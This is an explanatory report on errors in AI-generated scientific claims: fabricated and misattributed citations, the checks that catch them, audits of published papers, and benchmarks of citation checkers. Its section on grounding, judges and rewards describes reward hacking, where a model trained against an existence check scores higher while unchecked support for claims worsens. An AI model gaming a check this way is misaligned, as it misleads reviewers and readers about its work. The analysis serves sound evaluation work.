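# Which errors in AI-generated scientific claims survive cheap automated checks

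## Kinds of error, kinds of check, and how survival is measured

Large language models now draft literature reviews, dissertation chapters and in some cases whole papers about experiments that the model itself ran. Their prose is usually fluent, but their references and numbers are less dependable. Some references lead to no paper, others lead to real papers that do not support the sentence that cites them, and some numbers belong to a different experiment. Checking by hand takes more time than most reviewers have, so conferences and publishers have turned to software. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker over its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, according to Kim, Brendel and Reizinger in *HALLMARK* (2026). Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that the preprint server arXiv can now bar authors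 for a year if there is clear evidence, such as invented references, that they never checked a model's output.

Both penalties are heaviest for the kind of error that is easiest to look up. An automated check may miss other kinds, and a model that learns to pass the check may even make more of them.

### One sentence, six errors

Here is an invented sentence: "Okafor and Lind (2019) found that a low-salt diet lowered systolic blood pressure by 6.2 mmHg in adults with mild hypertension." The sentence is sound if the paper exists and reports exactly that, along with a fall of 1.4 mmHg in the comparison group.

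A sentence that cites a 2020 paper for a finding about low-salt diets can contain any of six kinds of error. It has a *fabricated reference* if the cited paper does not exist, and a *metadata error* if the paper is real but the citation gives the wrong year or journal. An *irrelevant citation* points to a real paper on another subject, such as the salt tolerance of barley. A *misattributed finding* is harder to spot, because the citation points to a real trial of low-salt diets in the right patients, but that trial measured only how well people kept to the diet. A *wrong number* might be 9.2, which appears nowhere in the paper, or 1.4, which the paper reports for the comparison group, and the difference between these two cases matters later in this report. The sentence draws an *unwarranted conclusion* if it reports the finding correctly but then concludes that low-salt diets prevent strokes,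 which the trial did not count.

Researchers classify these errors differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts citations of real papers into unrelated, peripheral, misreported, contradicted, partially supported and accurate. "Unrelated" corresponds to an irrelevant citation. "Peripheral", where the source is on the topic but never states the claim, corresponds to a misattributed finding, as do most "contradicted" cases. "Misreported" includes wrong numbers. Unwarranted conclusions mostly fall under "partially supported", which the paper grades as a minor error. That grading is debatable, because the remark about strokes would probably count as minor even though it is the part of the sentence a doctor might act on.

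The word "hallucination" also blurs the difference between kinds of error. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested chatbots on finding medical studies and counted two kinds separately. Of 7,676 matched citations, 232 had metadata errors, such as wrong years or page ranges. Another 23 citations led to no real publication. A single "hallucination rate" would have combined the two, and metadata errors would have made up about nine tenths of it.

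Human writers also make errors of content, so zero is the wrong baseline for these errors. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations in medical writing, nearly all of it older than ChatGPT. They estimate that 16.9% of citations misrepresented the source in some way and 8.0% did so seriously, and they found no improvement since the 1980s.

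### The checks, from cheap to expensive

The order below is a rough one, by cost per item.

| Check | What it compares | What it cannot detect even in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The reference with a template | All six errors, unless the fault happens to break the template |
| Existence lookup | The reference with records in bibliographic databases | Irrelevant citation, misattributed finding, wrong number, unwarranted conclusion |
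| Link and topic check | The link with the live web, then the subject of the page with the subject of the sentence | Metadata error, misattributed finding, wrong number, unwarranted conclusion |
| Presence check | The number with every number in the source or result files | Everything except a wrong number, and any wrong number that occurs elsewhere in the source |
| Support check | The sentence with the text of the source | Metadata error, and an unwarranted conclusion that the writer does not credit to the source |
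| Provenance check | The number and its description with the result of the run they name | Fabricated reference, metadata error, irrelevant citation, misattributed finding, unwarranted conclusion |
| Expert reading | The passage with the source, the data and the state of the field | None, if the expert has all three |

A format check is close to useless for catching invented references, because language models format references well. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references that pair a well-known journal with a title it never published, or that combine real surnames from the field into an author list matching no paper. Each part of the reference looks right by itself. A fabrication can be detected without a search only if it contains a crude error, such as placeholder author names or a future publication date.

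The simplest existence lookup checks whether the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, leads anywhere. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a more thorough tool. It consults a store of confirmed references, then follows any link in the citation, then queries bibliographic databases, and searches the open web only if those fail. It compares title, authors, venue, year and identifier separately, so it can distinguish a wrong year from an invented paper.

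Falling back on the open web to check a reference is risky. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, asked the free version of ChatGPT about a paper that does not exist, and it confirmed the paper because another journal's web page had cited it. Google Scholar makes the problem worse by creating stub records for works that appear only in reference lists. Better databases would fix these failures but not the larger problem that a perfect match shows only that a paper exists, not that it supports the claim it is cited for. *CiteCheck* (2026), another lookup tool, covers existence and metadata and explicitly excludes support.

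Checking further requires opening the source. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) puts web citations through three tests of rising difficulty: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic of the claim, and whether it supports the specific facts, numbers and dates. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a citation that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. The claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms is cited to a calculus textbook, which covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

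A support check has no text to read when a reference is fabricated, so the outcome depends on whether the software treats missing text as a failure. It may also skip conclusions. He et al. first trim each sentence to the part that the source should support, removing the citing author's own generalizations and implications. This is sensible for judging the citation, but the remark about strokes might never be checked.

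Numbers need separate treatment. A presence check on the salt trial would reject 9.2 and accept 1.4. Baethge and Jergas retell a real case of the same sort, in which an article referred to 42 patients and the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The number 42 is there; it counts something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers by AI research agents, programs that run experiments and write them up. There a presence check accepts 87–95% of the numbers that exist in the agent's files but belong to a different experiment, metric or run. Their provenance check, which scores whether the surrounding words identify the right result, is cheap to compute. The expense lies in obtaining the result files, which ordinary publishing does not supply. (Tests of whether a paper's numbers agree with one another need no files, but they cannot show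 which run a number came from.)

In practice, few citations get the slower check of whether the source supports the claim. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, advise examiners of student dissertations to check existence and metadata for the whole bibliography, and to check support only for a sample. This is reasonable advice for a busy examiner, but it means that most misattributed findings don't get a check that could catch them.

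### Survival and false alarms

The *survival rate* is the share of errors of one kind that a check passes. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags as faulty:

$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{errors passed}}{\text{all errors of that kind}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{sound items flagged}}{\text{all sound items}}$$

Either figure alone is easy to make look good. Flag everything, and no error survives; flag nothing, and there are no false alarms.

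On Kim and colleagues' benchmark of correct and corrupted references, a check that only tests the DOI catches 21.8% of the faulty entries, so 78.2% survive, and it flags 4.3% of the valid ones. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of bad references at a conference. At that rate, 1,000 references would contain 20 bad ones and 980 good ones. The DOI check would find about 4 of the bad ones and wrongly flag about 42 of the good ones, so roughly ten in eleven flags would be wrong. At the other extreme, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 catches 91.1% of faulty entries but flags 70.2% of valid ones. On the same 1,000 references, it would raise some 700 flags, of which about 18 would be correct. Somebody has to review those flags, and that workload may decide whether a conference can use the check at all.

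A flag may also mean only that the check could not verify an item, not that the item is false. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a lookup service, which marked seven as suspicious. All seven were real papers with defects in their records, such as a missing DOI or an altered title. Provenance checks have the same problem on a larger scale. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' confirmation sample, human annotators judged that 57% of the claims the checker did not certify were traceable.

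Kim and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a good reference flagged as bad, while Leung and colleagues use it to mean a bad citation accepted as good. The false positive rate in Leung and colleagues' paper is therefore a survival rate, and the false negative rate is a false alarm rate.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which items are sound. Expert readers usually decide that, and they sometimes disagree. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.73 across the seven medical studies that Baethge and Jergas judged to have reported it adequately, and was about 0.75 for the three annotators used by He and colleagues. Disagreement between annotators can change the measured rates substantially. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the model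 GPT-5.2 missed one of the 46 claims that one annotator had labelled unsupported, and raised few false alarms. Measured against a second annotator, it flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported. The annotators labelled different claims, so some of that gap may come from the material, but a difference of a few points between two checkers probably means little.

### Grounding, judges and rewards

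*Retrieval grounding* means giving a model retrieved documents and having it write from them and cite them. In the design Tay describes, the system searches a fixed index of papers and attaches an identifier to each passage it finds. The model cites passages in its answer using only those identifiers. Ordinary code then checks that each identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the stored title, authors and year. Since the model never writes a reference, it cannot invent one. But this design doesn't catch errors in the index or misreadings of correctly retrieved papers. A chatbot that searches the open web usually has no fixed index, so it lacks much of this protection.

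An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades text or verifies claims. Most automated topic and support checks rely on one, because comparing a sentence with a paper requires some reading. Price is a poor guide to a judge's quality. In Leung and colleagues' comparison of eight judges, the most expensive cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but their accuracy on factual support was statistically indistinguishable. Judges can also be consistent but biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges that gave nearly the same verdicts every time while strongly favouring answers in a particular position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found less of this bias in stronger judges, though one of them still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A majority vote helped little because the judges' errors were not independent.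 Both experiments involved choosing between two answers, so the percentages do not carry over to support checks. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested a task closer to support checking, in which judges decided whether a cited document was still in force. Given a publisher's record of replacements, they did almost as well as a plain lookup. Where the record had gaps, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone.

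Checks used in training can also shape how a model writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and training adjusts the language model to score higher while keeping it close to the original model. The score can also come from a fixed rule or an LLM judge. An existence lookup would be one such rule, giving one point for each reference that resolves.

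*Reward hacking* is scoring higher on the measured reward while doing worse on what the reward was meant to measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes $\hat{J}$ for average performance on the score and $J$ for average performance on the real task. The telltale sign, from one step of optimization to the next, is

$$\hat{J}_{t+1} > \hat{J}_t \quad\text{while}\quad J_{t+1} < J_t.$$

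Generating many drafts and keeping the one that scores best applies the same pressure as training, and so does rewriting the prompt until scores go up. Wahi cites a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge tended to pass. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change. This case does not show the sign described above, because $J$ stayed level, but the higher pass rate was still not evidence of improvement.

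There is a theoretical reason to expect unchecked qualities to suffer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a model that the economists Holmström and Milgrom devised for employees whose bosses can measure only part of the job. A developer cares about quality $i$ with weight $w_i$. The evaluation rewards a checked quality with weight $r_i$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. The system then acts as if the weights were

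$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if checked}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if unchecked}.$$

As an invented example, suppose there are two qualities, "the reference exists" (checked) and "the reference supports the sentence" (unchecked), with $w=r=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Their weights become 1 and 0.5, respectively. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the effort spent on each is proportional to the square of its weight, so 80% goes to existence and 20% to support, although the developer wanted an even split.

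The argument depends heavily on a fixed budget of effort and, in the main proof, on each quality requiring separate effort. The second assumption would fail for a model that learned to open a paper before citing it, since this would improve both existence and support. The proof also compares the trained system with an ideal one, and an untrained model is far from ideal. The theorem therefore gives reason to suspect that support gets worse when training rewards existence, but only a before-and-after experiment can show whether it does.

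### Composition effect and displacement

Such experiments are easy to misread, because misattributed findings can become a larger share of the remaining errors even when no new ones are introduced. Suppose a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations includes 100 that are fabricated, 150 that misattribute a finding and 50 that carry a wrong number. A lookup finds 95 of the fabricated citations and raises no false alarms. One editor deletes those 95. Another replaces each with a real paper on roughly the right topic, but 57 of the replacements do not support the sentences that cite them.

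| | Before the lookup | After deletion | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1,000 | 905 | 1,000 |
| Fabricated | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Misattributed | 150 | 150 | 207 |
| Wrong number | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All errors | 300 | 205 | 262 |
| Misattributed, as a share of errors | 50% | 73% | 79% |

Deletion raises misattribution's share of all errors from half to nearly three quarters, but the same 150 sentences are misattributed as before. This is a *composition effect*, a rise in one error's share of the remaining errors because other errors were removed. Replacement adds 57 new misattributions, and only this is *displacement*, a rise in the rate of an unchecked fault caused by optimizing against a check for another fault. Running the lookup again could not distinguish the two lists, because each still contains 5 fabricated references.

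Displacement doesn't necessarily make a text worse overall. The second editor's list has 38 fewer errors than the original. But 57 errors that a lookup could find have become errors that only a support check or a careful reader could find. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether anyone will run that check or read that carefully.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. After deletion, misattributions make up 16.6% of the surviving citations, up from 15.0% at the start, only because there are fewer citations. Counting misattributions per sentence of the original draft avoids this. A model trained with the check has no original draft to count against, so the fair comparison is with the same model, given the same questions, before its training included the check.

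## Looking up the references of millions of published papers

Looking up whether cited works exist requires only a reference list, so researchers can do it for millions of published papers. Two groups did so in 2026. Both found that references to non-existent works had multiplied since 2023, but their rates for biomedical papers differ by at least a factor of 20.

### References with a PubMed number

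Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. They took papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. The set contained 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references (HealthDay, 2026).

The team checked only those references that had a PubMed identifier (PMID), the number PubMed gives each of its records. About 97.1 million had one, and the team left out the other 23%. HealthDay and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) both specify a PMID in their accounts of the letter. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) mentions only a "claimed identifier" looked up in PubMed and in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, which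 could wrongly suggest that a DOI was enough.

For each remaining reference, the software fetched the record behind the identifier and scored how closely it matched the reference as printed. It ran the mismatches through filters meant to remove false alarms, such as informally abbreviated titles, then searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and the open catalogue OpenAlex. The team classified a mismatch as a reference error if the work turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

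They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with fabricated references rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. Tay points out that the "twelvefold" rise in press reports refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

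The team put the system's precision at 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are probably real works. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), that validation covered 500 records, and Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, complained that the letter omits considerable detail about its methods. A bigger gap is that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught, so 4,046 can't be read as an estimate of the total.

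### Titles without a match

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 onward. The papers came from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, SSRN (working papers in social science and law) and PubMed Central. They did not require references to have an identifier, and they did not try to prove that any individual reference was fabricated.

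Their software first searched for each title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them. A small language model then removed entries that were not academic references, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Re-extracting badly parsed titles lowered it to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar found matches for some of the rest.

What was left still included real works that the catalogues lack. But that residue existed before language models did, and its rate held fairly steady through late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the old rate as the error of their own method and count only the excess. They use a regression, but the idea is a subtraction:

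$$\text{hallucinated share}_t \approx \text{unmatched share}_t - \text{unmatched share before language models}$$

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That was about 12,700 references in one month. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trend held until December. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central and is extrapolated from a sample of one paper in ten.

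Subtracting the baseline works only if the baseline has not changed. If authors since 2023 have cited more very recent preprints, which catalogues index late, the share of unmatched references would rise even if language models fabricated none. Zhao and colleagues have evidence against this explanation. arXiv subfields with more signs of machine-assisted writing have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and so do individual papers with more of these signs. This makes language models the most likely main cause, though fields that adopted chatbots early may also cite more new preprints.

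### Why the biomedical rates differ

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, a rate of about 0.004%, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, or one in 370, is about 65 times as high.

Part of the difference is due to timing. The Lancet total covers three years, and fabrications were rare in the first, while the 0.27% figure is for August 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, roughly 0.013% of the checked references were fabricated. The 0.27% figure is still about 20 times higher.

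The PMID rule probably explains much of the rest. A paper that does not exist has no PMID, so an invented reference could enter the Lancet audit only if it carried another paper's PMID. A model might have made up that number. A reader's comment under the Retraction Watch article proposes instead that software at the publisher or at PubMed Central attached the nearest real record, and that the most blatant fakes are among the excluded 23%. This is unproven but numerically possible, because only about 1.2% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated to account for all of Zhao and colleagues' excess.

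The studies also define an invented reference differently. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as invented only after it had failed a comparison, several filters and four database searches. Each step keeps some real works out of the count, and presumably some invented ones too. Zhao and colleagues' excess can include real papers whose titles a model has reworded so heavily that the match fails. But they accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so their count misses invented references that other authors have copied.

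The Lancet figure is best read as a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a better guide to how common the problem is, but they cannot identify any particular reference as fake, which a journal editor would need.

Both audits find that the rise steepened in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to the months between submission and publication. This cannot fully explain the delay, because Zhao and colleagues see the same steepening in preprints, which appear almost immediately. They suggest that the change came when chatbots began to search the web and assemble citations by themselves.

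### Conference proceedings

Three smaller audits examined peer-reviewed papers from computer science conferences. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered eight conferences in artificial intelligence and security. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) applied a checker to accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences and one security conference.

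| Audit | What counts | How the auditors confirmed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A reference nobody can trace, or a real work with a seriously wrong title or other details | At least two manual checks of every flagged reference | 739 references in 604 of 56,381 papers (1.07%), 2020–2025 |
| Bienz and colleagues | A title that is not at the cited place and that no web search finds, including reworded titles of real papers | Manual check of every imperfect match | None in 2021; 38 references in 13 of 353 papers (3.7%) in 2025 |
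| Russinovich and colleagues | A non-existent work, or a real one with a substantially wrong author list | Automated web search for unresolved cases | In 2025, about one NeurIPS or USENIX Security paper in 20 had two or more |

These results look incompatible at first. Xu and colleagues found 11 USENIX Security papers with an invalid reference in six years. One paper in 20 would be about 22 in 2025 alone, each with at least two. Much of the difference may lie in the authors' names. Xu and colleagues' software compared titles only, so a real title with an invented author list passed. Russinovich and colleagues count that as a hallucination, although it is a metadata error, if a gross one. It is also common: Bienz and colleagues, who tallied it separately, found 46 references in the 2025 proceedings for which more than half of the listed authors were wrong, and none in 2021. (The 46 include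 the references that led to no paper at all.)

The amount of human checking differs just as much. Bienz and colleagues' software flagged every reference that wasn't a perfect match, which left 5 to 10 per paper for a person to look up. Xu and colleagues flagged a title only if it was less than 90% similar to the closest one on record. That produced 2,530 flags in 56,381 papers, and 16 assistants still needed about a month to review them. More than half of the flagged references were valid, another fifth were websites and similar sources, and 603, about a quarter, were untraceable.

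To see what the looser filter had missed, Xu and colleagues checked a sample of 400 references that it had passed and found none invalid. But zero in 400 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 0.75%, which would mean about 16,000 undetected errors in 2.2 million references.

Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61% did in 2025. If the earlier average had continued, about 130 papers would have been affected in 2025 instead of about 235, so the earlier rate would account for more than half of that year's cases.

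Audits of other fields also find a recent rise from a low level. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, and notes that most suspicious-looking references were ordinary mismatches.

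### How much review and moderation stop

Conference proceedings alone don't show what share of fabricated references survives peer review, because nobody counted the fabricated references in rejected papers. For arXiv, Zhao and colleagues had data on both accepted manuscripts and 30,981 that moderators had rejected. They found non-existent references in the rejected manuscripts at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, but estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past moderation. Moderators do not audit reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults.

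Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked the versions later published in journals, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still present. This figure covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it excludes manuscripts that editors rejected over their references. It measures how rarely review and editing remove hallucinated references before publication.

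According to the Association for Computational Linguistics, reviewers for its 2026 conference identified many non-existent references, but a final check of the accepted papers found others in more than 100 of them (ACL, 2026).

Invented references can look real enough for reviewers to miss. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, Topaz and colleagues found that 18 of 30 references were invented. Each fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and had a plausible recent date. Only a search would have exposed them, and 23 of the 30 reviewers who answered Xu and colleagues' survey said that they do not check references thoroughly. In one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans, software checked references for about four cents a paper. When Topaz and colleagues ran their audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

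### Who or what wrote the reference

None of these audits proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Untraceable references existed before chatbots. Xu and colleagues found one in a paper from USENIX Security 2022, a conference held before ChatGPT's release. The paper cites an article called "Heimdallr" from a 2021 symposium, but the symposium's full proceedings contain no such article. Tay traced another non-existent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021.

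People also copy errors from each other and from databases. Sixteen papers in Xu and colleagues' collection cite a well-known machine-learning paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title, probably copied from the "cite" button on the reviewing site OpenReview. An author today could copy a model's invented reference from Google Scholar without ever having used a model. Topaz and colleagues also name paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, as a possible cause, and Zhao and colleagues' subtraction would not correct for growth in that trade.

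Disclosures don't reliably show whether AI was used for a paper's citations. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to declare any use of AI, and no paper declared using it for citations. One paper had a reference with a link ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds, though the reference was real and its authors had declared using AI only for help with grammar. The evidence that models caused most of the increase is good, but it concerns papers as a group and doesn't show whether a model produced a particular reference.

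The audits also don't show whether the rise has continued, since their data stop in August 2025 and February 2026. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a reference outright, though it still garbled titles, authors and DOIs. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10 to 30 references on a given field and found that 51% of GPT-5's were invalid. However, they reached the models through an outside service, where web search may not have worked as it does in the chatbot. Both tests are now old. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

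### Real papers, wrong claims

All of these audits check only whether a cited paper exists, so they cannot detect a real paper cited for a claim it does not make. Zhao and colleagues consider that the more common problem, and the older medical literature supports them. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0% of citations seriously misrepresent their source, which is about 30 times the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues give for fabricated references in PubMed Central.

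A lookup cannot show whether language models have raised that 8%. Zhao and colleagues found a hint that models affect real references too. In papers with hallucinated references, the valid references lean towards prominent authors, as the invented ones do. Models may well have suggested some of those valid references, and an author who did not check whether the cited papers exist is unlikely to have read the real ones.

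## Citation checkers tested on reference lists with known errors

Several groups have tested citation checkers on lists where they already knew which references were faulty. These tests can measure how many invented references a checker misses. Audits of published papers can't measure this directly, because nobody knows how many invented references the papers contain. The test results range from almost perfect to no better than guessing, and much of that variation seems to come from differences in the references tested rather than in the software.

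### From a PDF to a verdict

A checker first splits each reference into fields such as title, authors and year. It then searches one or more databases for a matching record, compares the two field by field, and decides whether the differences justify flagging the reference.

Splitting often goes wrong, because a PDF records where characters sit on a page and not where a title ends. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, ran 5,514 references from 50 AI survey papers through a checker and reported that 939 of them, or 17.0%, were "phantoms". For 737 of the 939, however, the software had found a partly matching title, and İlter attributes the mismatch to text garbled during extraction. Another 154 had a DOI that led nowhere, and some 33 of those DOIs appear to have lost their endings in the same way. Only 48 references, 0.9% of the total, matched nothing at all. A later version of the paper has the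 title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

Li and colleagues show the same effect with a tool called Hallucinator. When they gave it sound references in BibTeX, which already separates the fields, it flagged 3.0% of them. When they supplied the references as PDFs, it returned verdicts on only 579 of 1,015, presumably because it failed to extract the rest, and it flagged 17.1% of the 579. Replacing fixed rules with a language model improved parsing in Li and colleagues' own checker, CiteTracer, raising the share of correctly extracted author lists from 85.6% to 98.2%.

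The search step fails when a real work is missing from the databases. *HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that runs offline, so reviewers need not upload confidential manuscripts. It takes about seven seconds per paper on a recent laptop. Its coverage is limited because it searches only stored copies of arXiv and two catalogues of computing papers. One of the paper's illustrations includes a reference to *Intention*, a philosophy book by Elizabeth Anscombe that none of these collections is meant to hold.

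Other checkers query several databases in turn and stop at the first good match. Invented references take the longest to check because they go through every database without a match. In *CiteCheck*, the search took 13.0 seconds on average for an invented reference and 6.3 seconds for a correct one.

HalluCiteChecker compares only titles and accepts a reference if its title is at least 90% similar to a real paper's. Suppose a real paper is called "Effect of a low-salt diet on blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension". A made-up reference that says "low-fat" instead of "low-salt" would pass, because the titles differ by two character edits in 76 and are about 97% similar.

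Comparing more fields helps, but somebody has to decide how much each one counts. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* uses the score

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v,$$

where $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure agreement on title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. The year counts half if it is off by one and nothing if it is off by more. A reference scoring at least 0.85 counts as existing, one below 0.60 as fabricated, and anything between as unresolved.

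A correct reference to a preprint scores 0.80 if the database holds only the journal version published two years later, because the title and authors match but the year and venue don't. A reference with a real title and the right year and venue but a completely invented author list also scores 0.80. No threshold can therefore accept the first reference and reject the second.

The unresolved group therefore contains both fabricated and real references. Of the 35 unresolved references in a hand check of 100 labels, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and the human checkers could not resolve the other 15 either. A tool that treats the whole group as sound misses fabrications, and one that flags the whole group raises false alarms.

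### Five tools on the same 104 references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) give the clearest comparison of publicly available tools. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found problems in 33, and ran five checkers on all 104. One of the checkers was RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues used for their conference audit.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Survival rate | Sound references flagged (of 71) | False alarm rate |
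|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 3.0% | 36 | 50.7% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 6.1% | 34 | 47.9% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 12.1% | 28 | 39.4% |
| HalRef | 24 | 27.3% | 53 | 74.6% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 45.5% | 20 | 28.2% |

The tools that caught the most faulty references also flagged about half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the faulty references, as expected of a tool that doesn't check authors, venues or identifiers. HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags didn't help distinguish between them on this set. It is designed for PDFs in the Association for Computational Linguistics layout, which may explain part of the failure.

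Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are useful for preliminary screening but not for final decisions. Some of them are less useful than this suggests. Nearly a third of the references in the test were faulty, and ordinary reference lists have far fewer errors.

### What a flag is worth when fabrications are rare

Let $p$ be the share of references that are faulty, $q$ the survival rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Then

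$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{(1-q)\,p}{(1-q)\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Among the archives Zhao and colleagues studied, SSRN had the highest estimated rate of fabricated references, at 1.91%. At that rate, about 19 in 1,000 references would be fabricated. With the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag about 18 of those 19, but also about 497 of the 981 others, so one flag in 28 would be right. An editor who followed up every flag would have to check about half the list by hand.

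HalluCiteChecker would raise fewer false alarms, about 276, but it would find only 10 of the 19 fabrications, so about one flag in 28 would be correct, the same as with RefChecker. If 0.27% of references were fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, only about one in 190 of RefChecker's flags would be correct.

This illustration is rough because the three documents are a tiny sample, and one of them supplied 26 of the 33 faulty references. Even if the documents were typical, with only 71 sound references, RefChecker's actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 62%. Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong titles, mismatched authors, bad DOIs and out-of-date publication details as problems, so the 32 catches do not show how well RefChecker finds invented works in particular. On a real list, some of the 497 "false alarms" would point to metadata errors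 that an author should correct anyway. None of this is likely to make the tools reliable as automatic judges. If 2% of references are fabricated, even a checker that catches every fabrication needs a false alarm rate below about 2% for most of its flags to be right.

### The builders' own tests

Three other checkers did much better, all in tests designed by their builders. Two were also tested on faulty references from real manuscripts. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested its system alongside general chatbot models and GPTZero, a commercial detector.

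| Checker | Test set | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | Synthetic, as PDFs | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) | 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) |
| CiteTracer | Real, from rejected submissions | 929 of 957 (97.1%) | The set has no sound references |
| CiteAudit | Synthetic | 2,428 of 2,500 (97.1%) | 136 of 3,586 (3.8%) |
| CiteAudit | Real | 444 of 467 (95.1%) | 149 of 2,889 (5.2%) |
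| GPTZero | Synthetic | 1,809 of 2,500 (72.4%) | 623 of 3,586 (17.4%) |
| GPTZero | Real | 338 of 467 (72.4%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47.0%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Synthetic | 2,284 of 2,500 (91.4%) | 0 of 3,586 (0%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Real | 366 of 467 (78.4%) | 1,379 of 2,889 (47.7%) |

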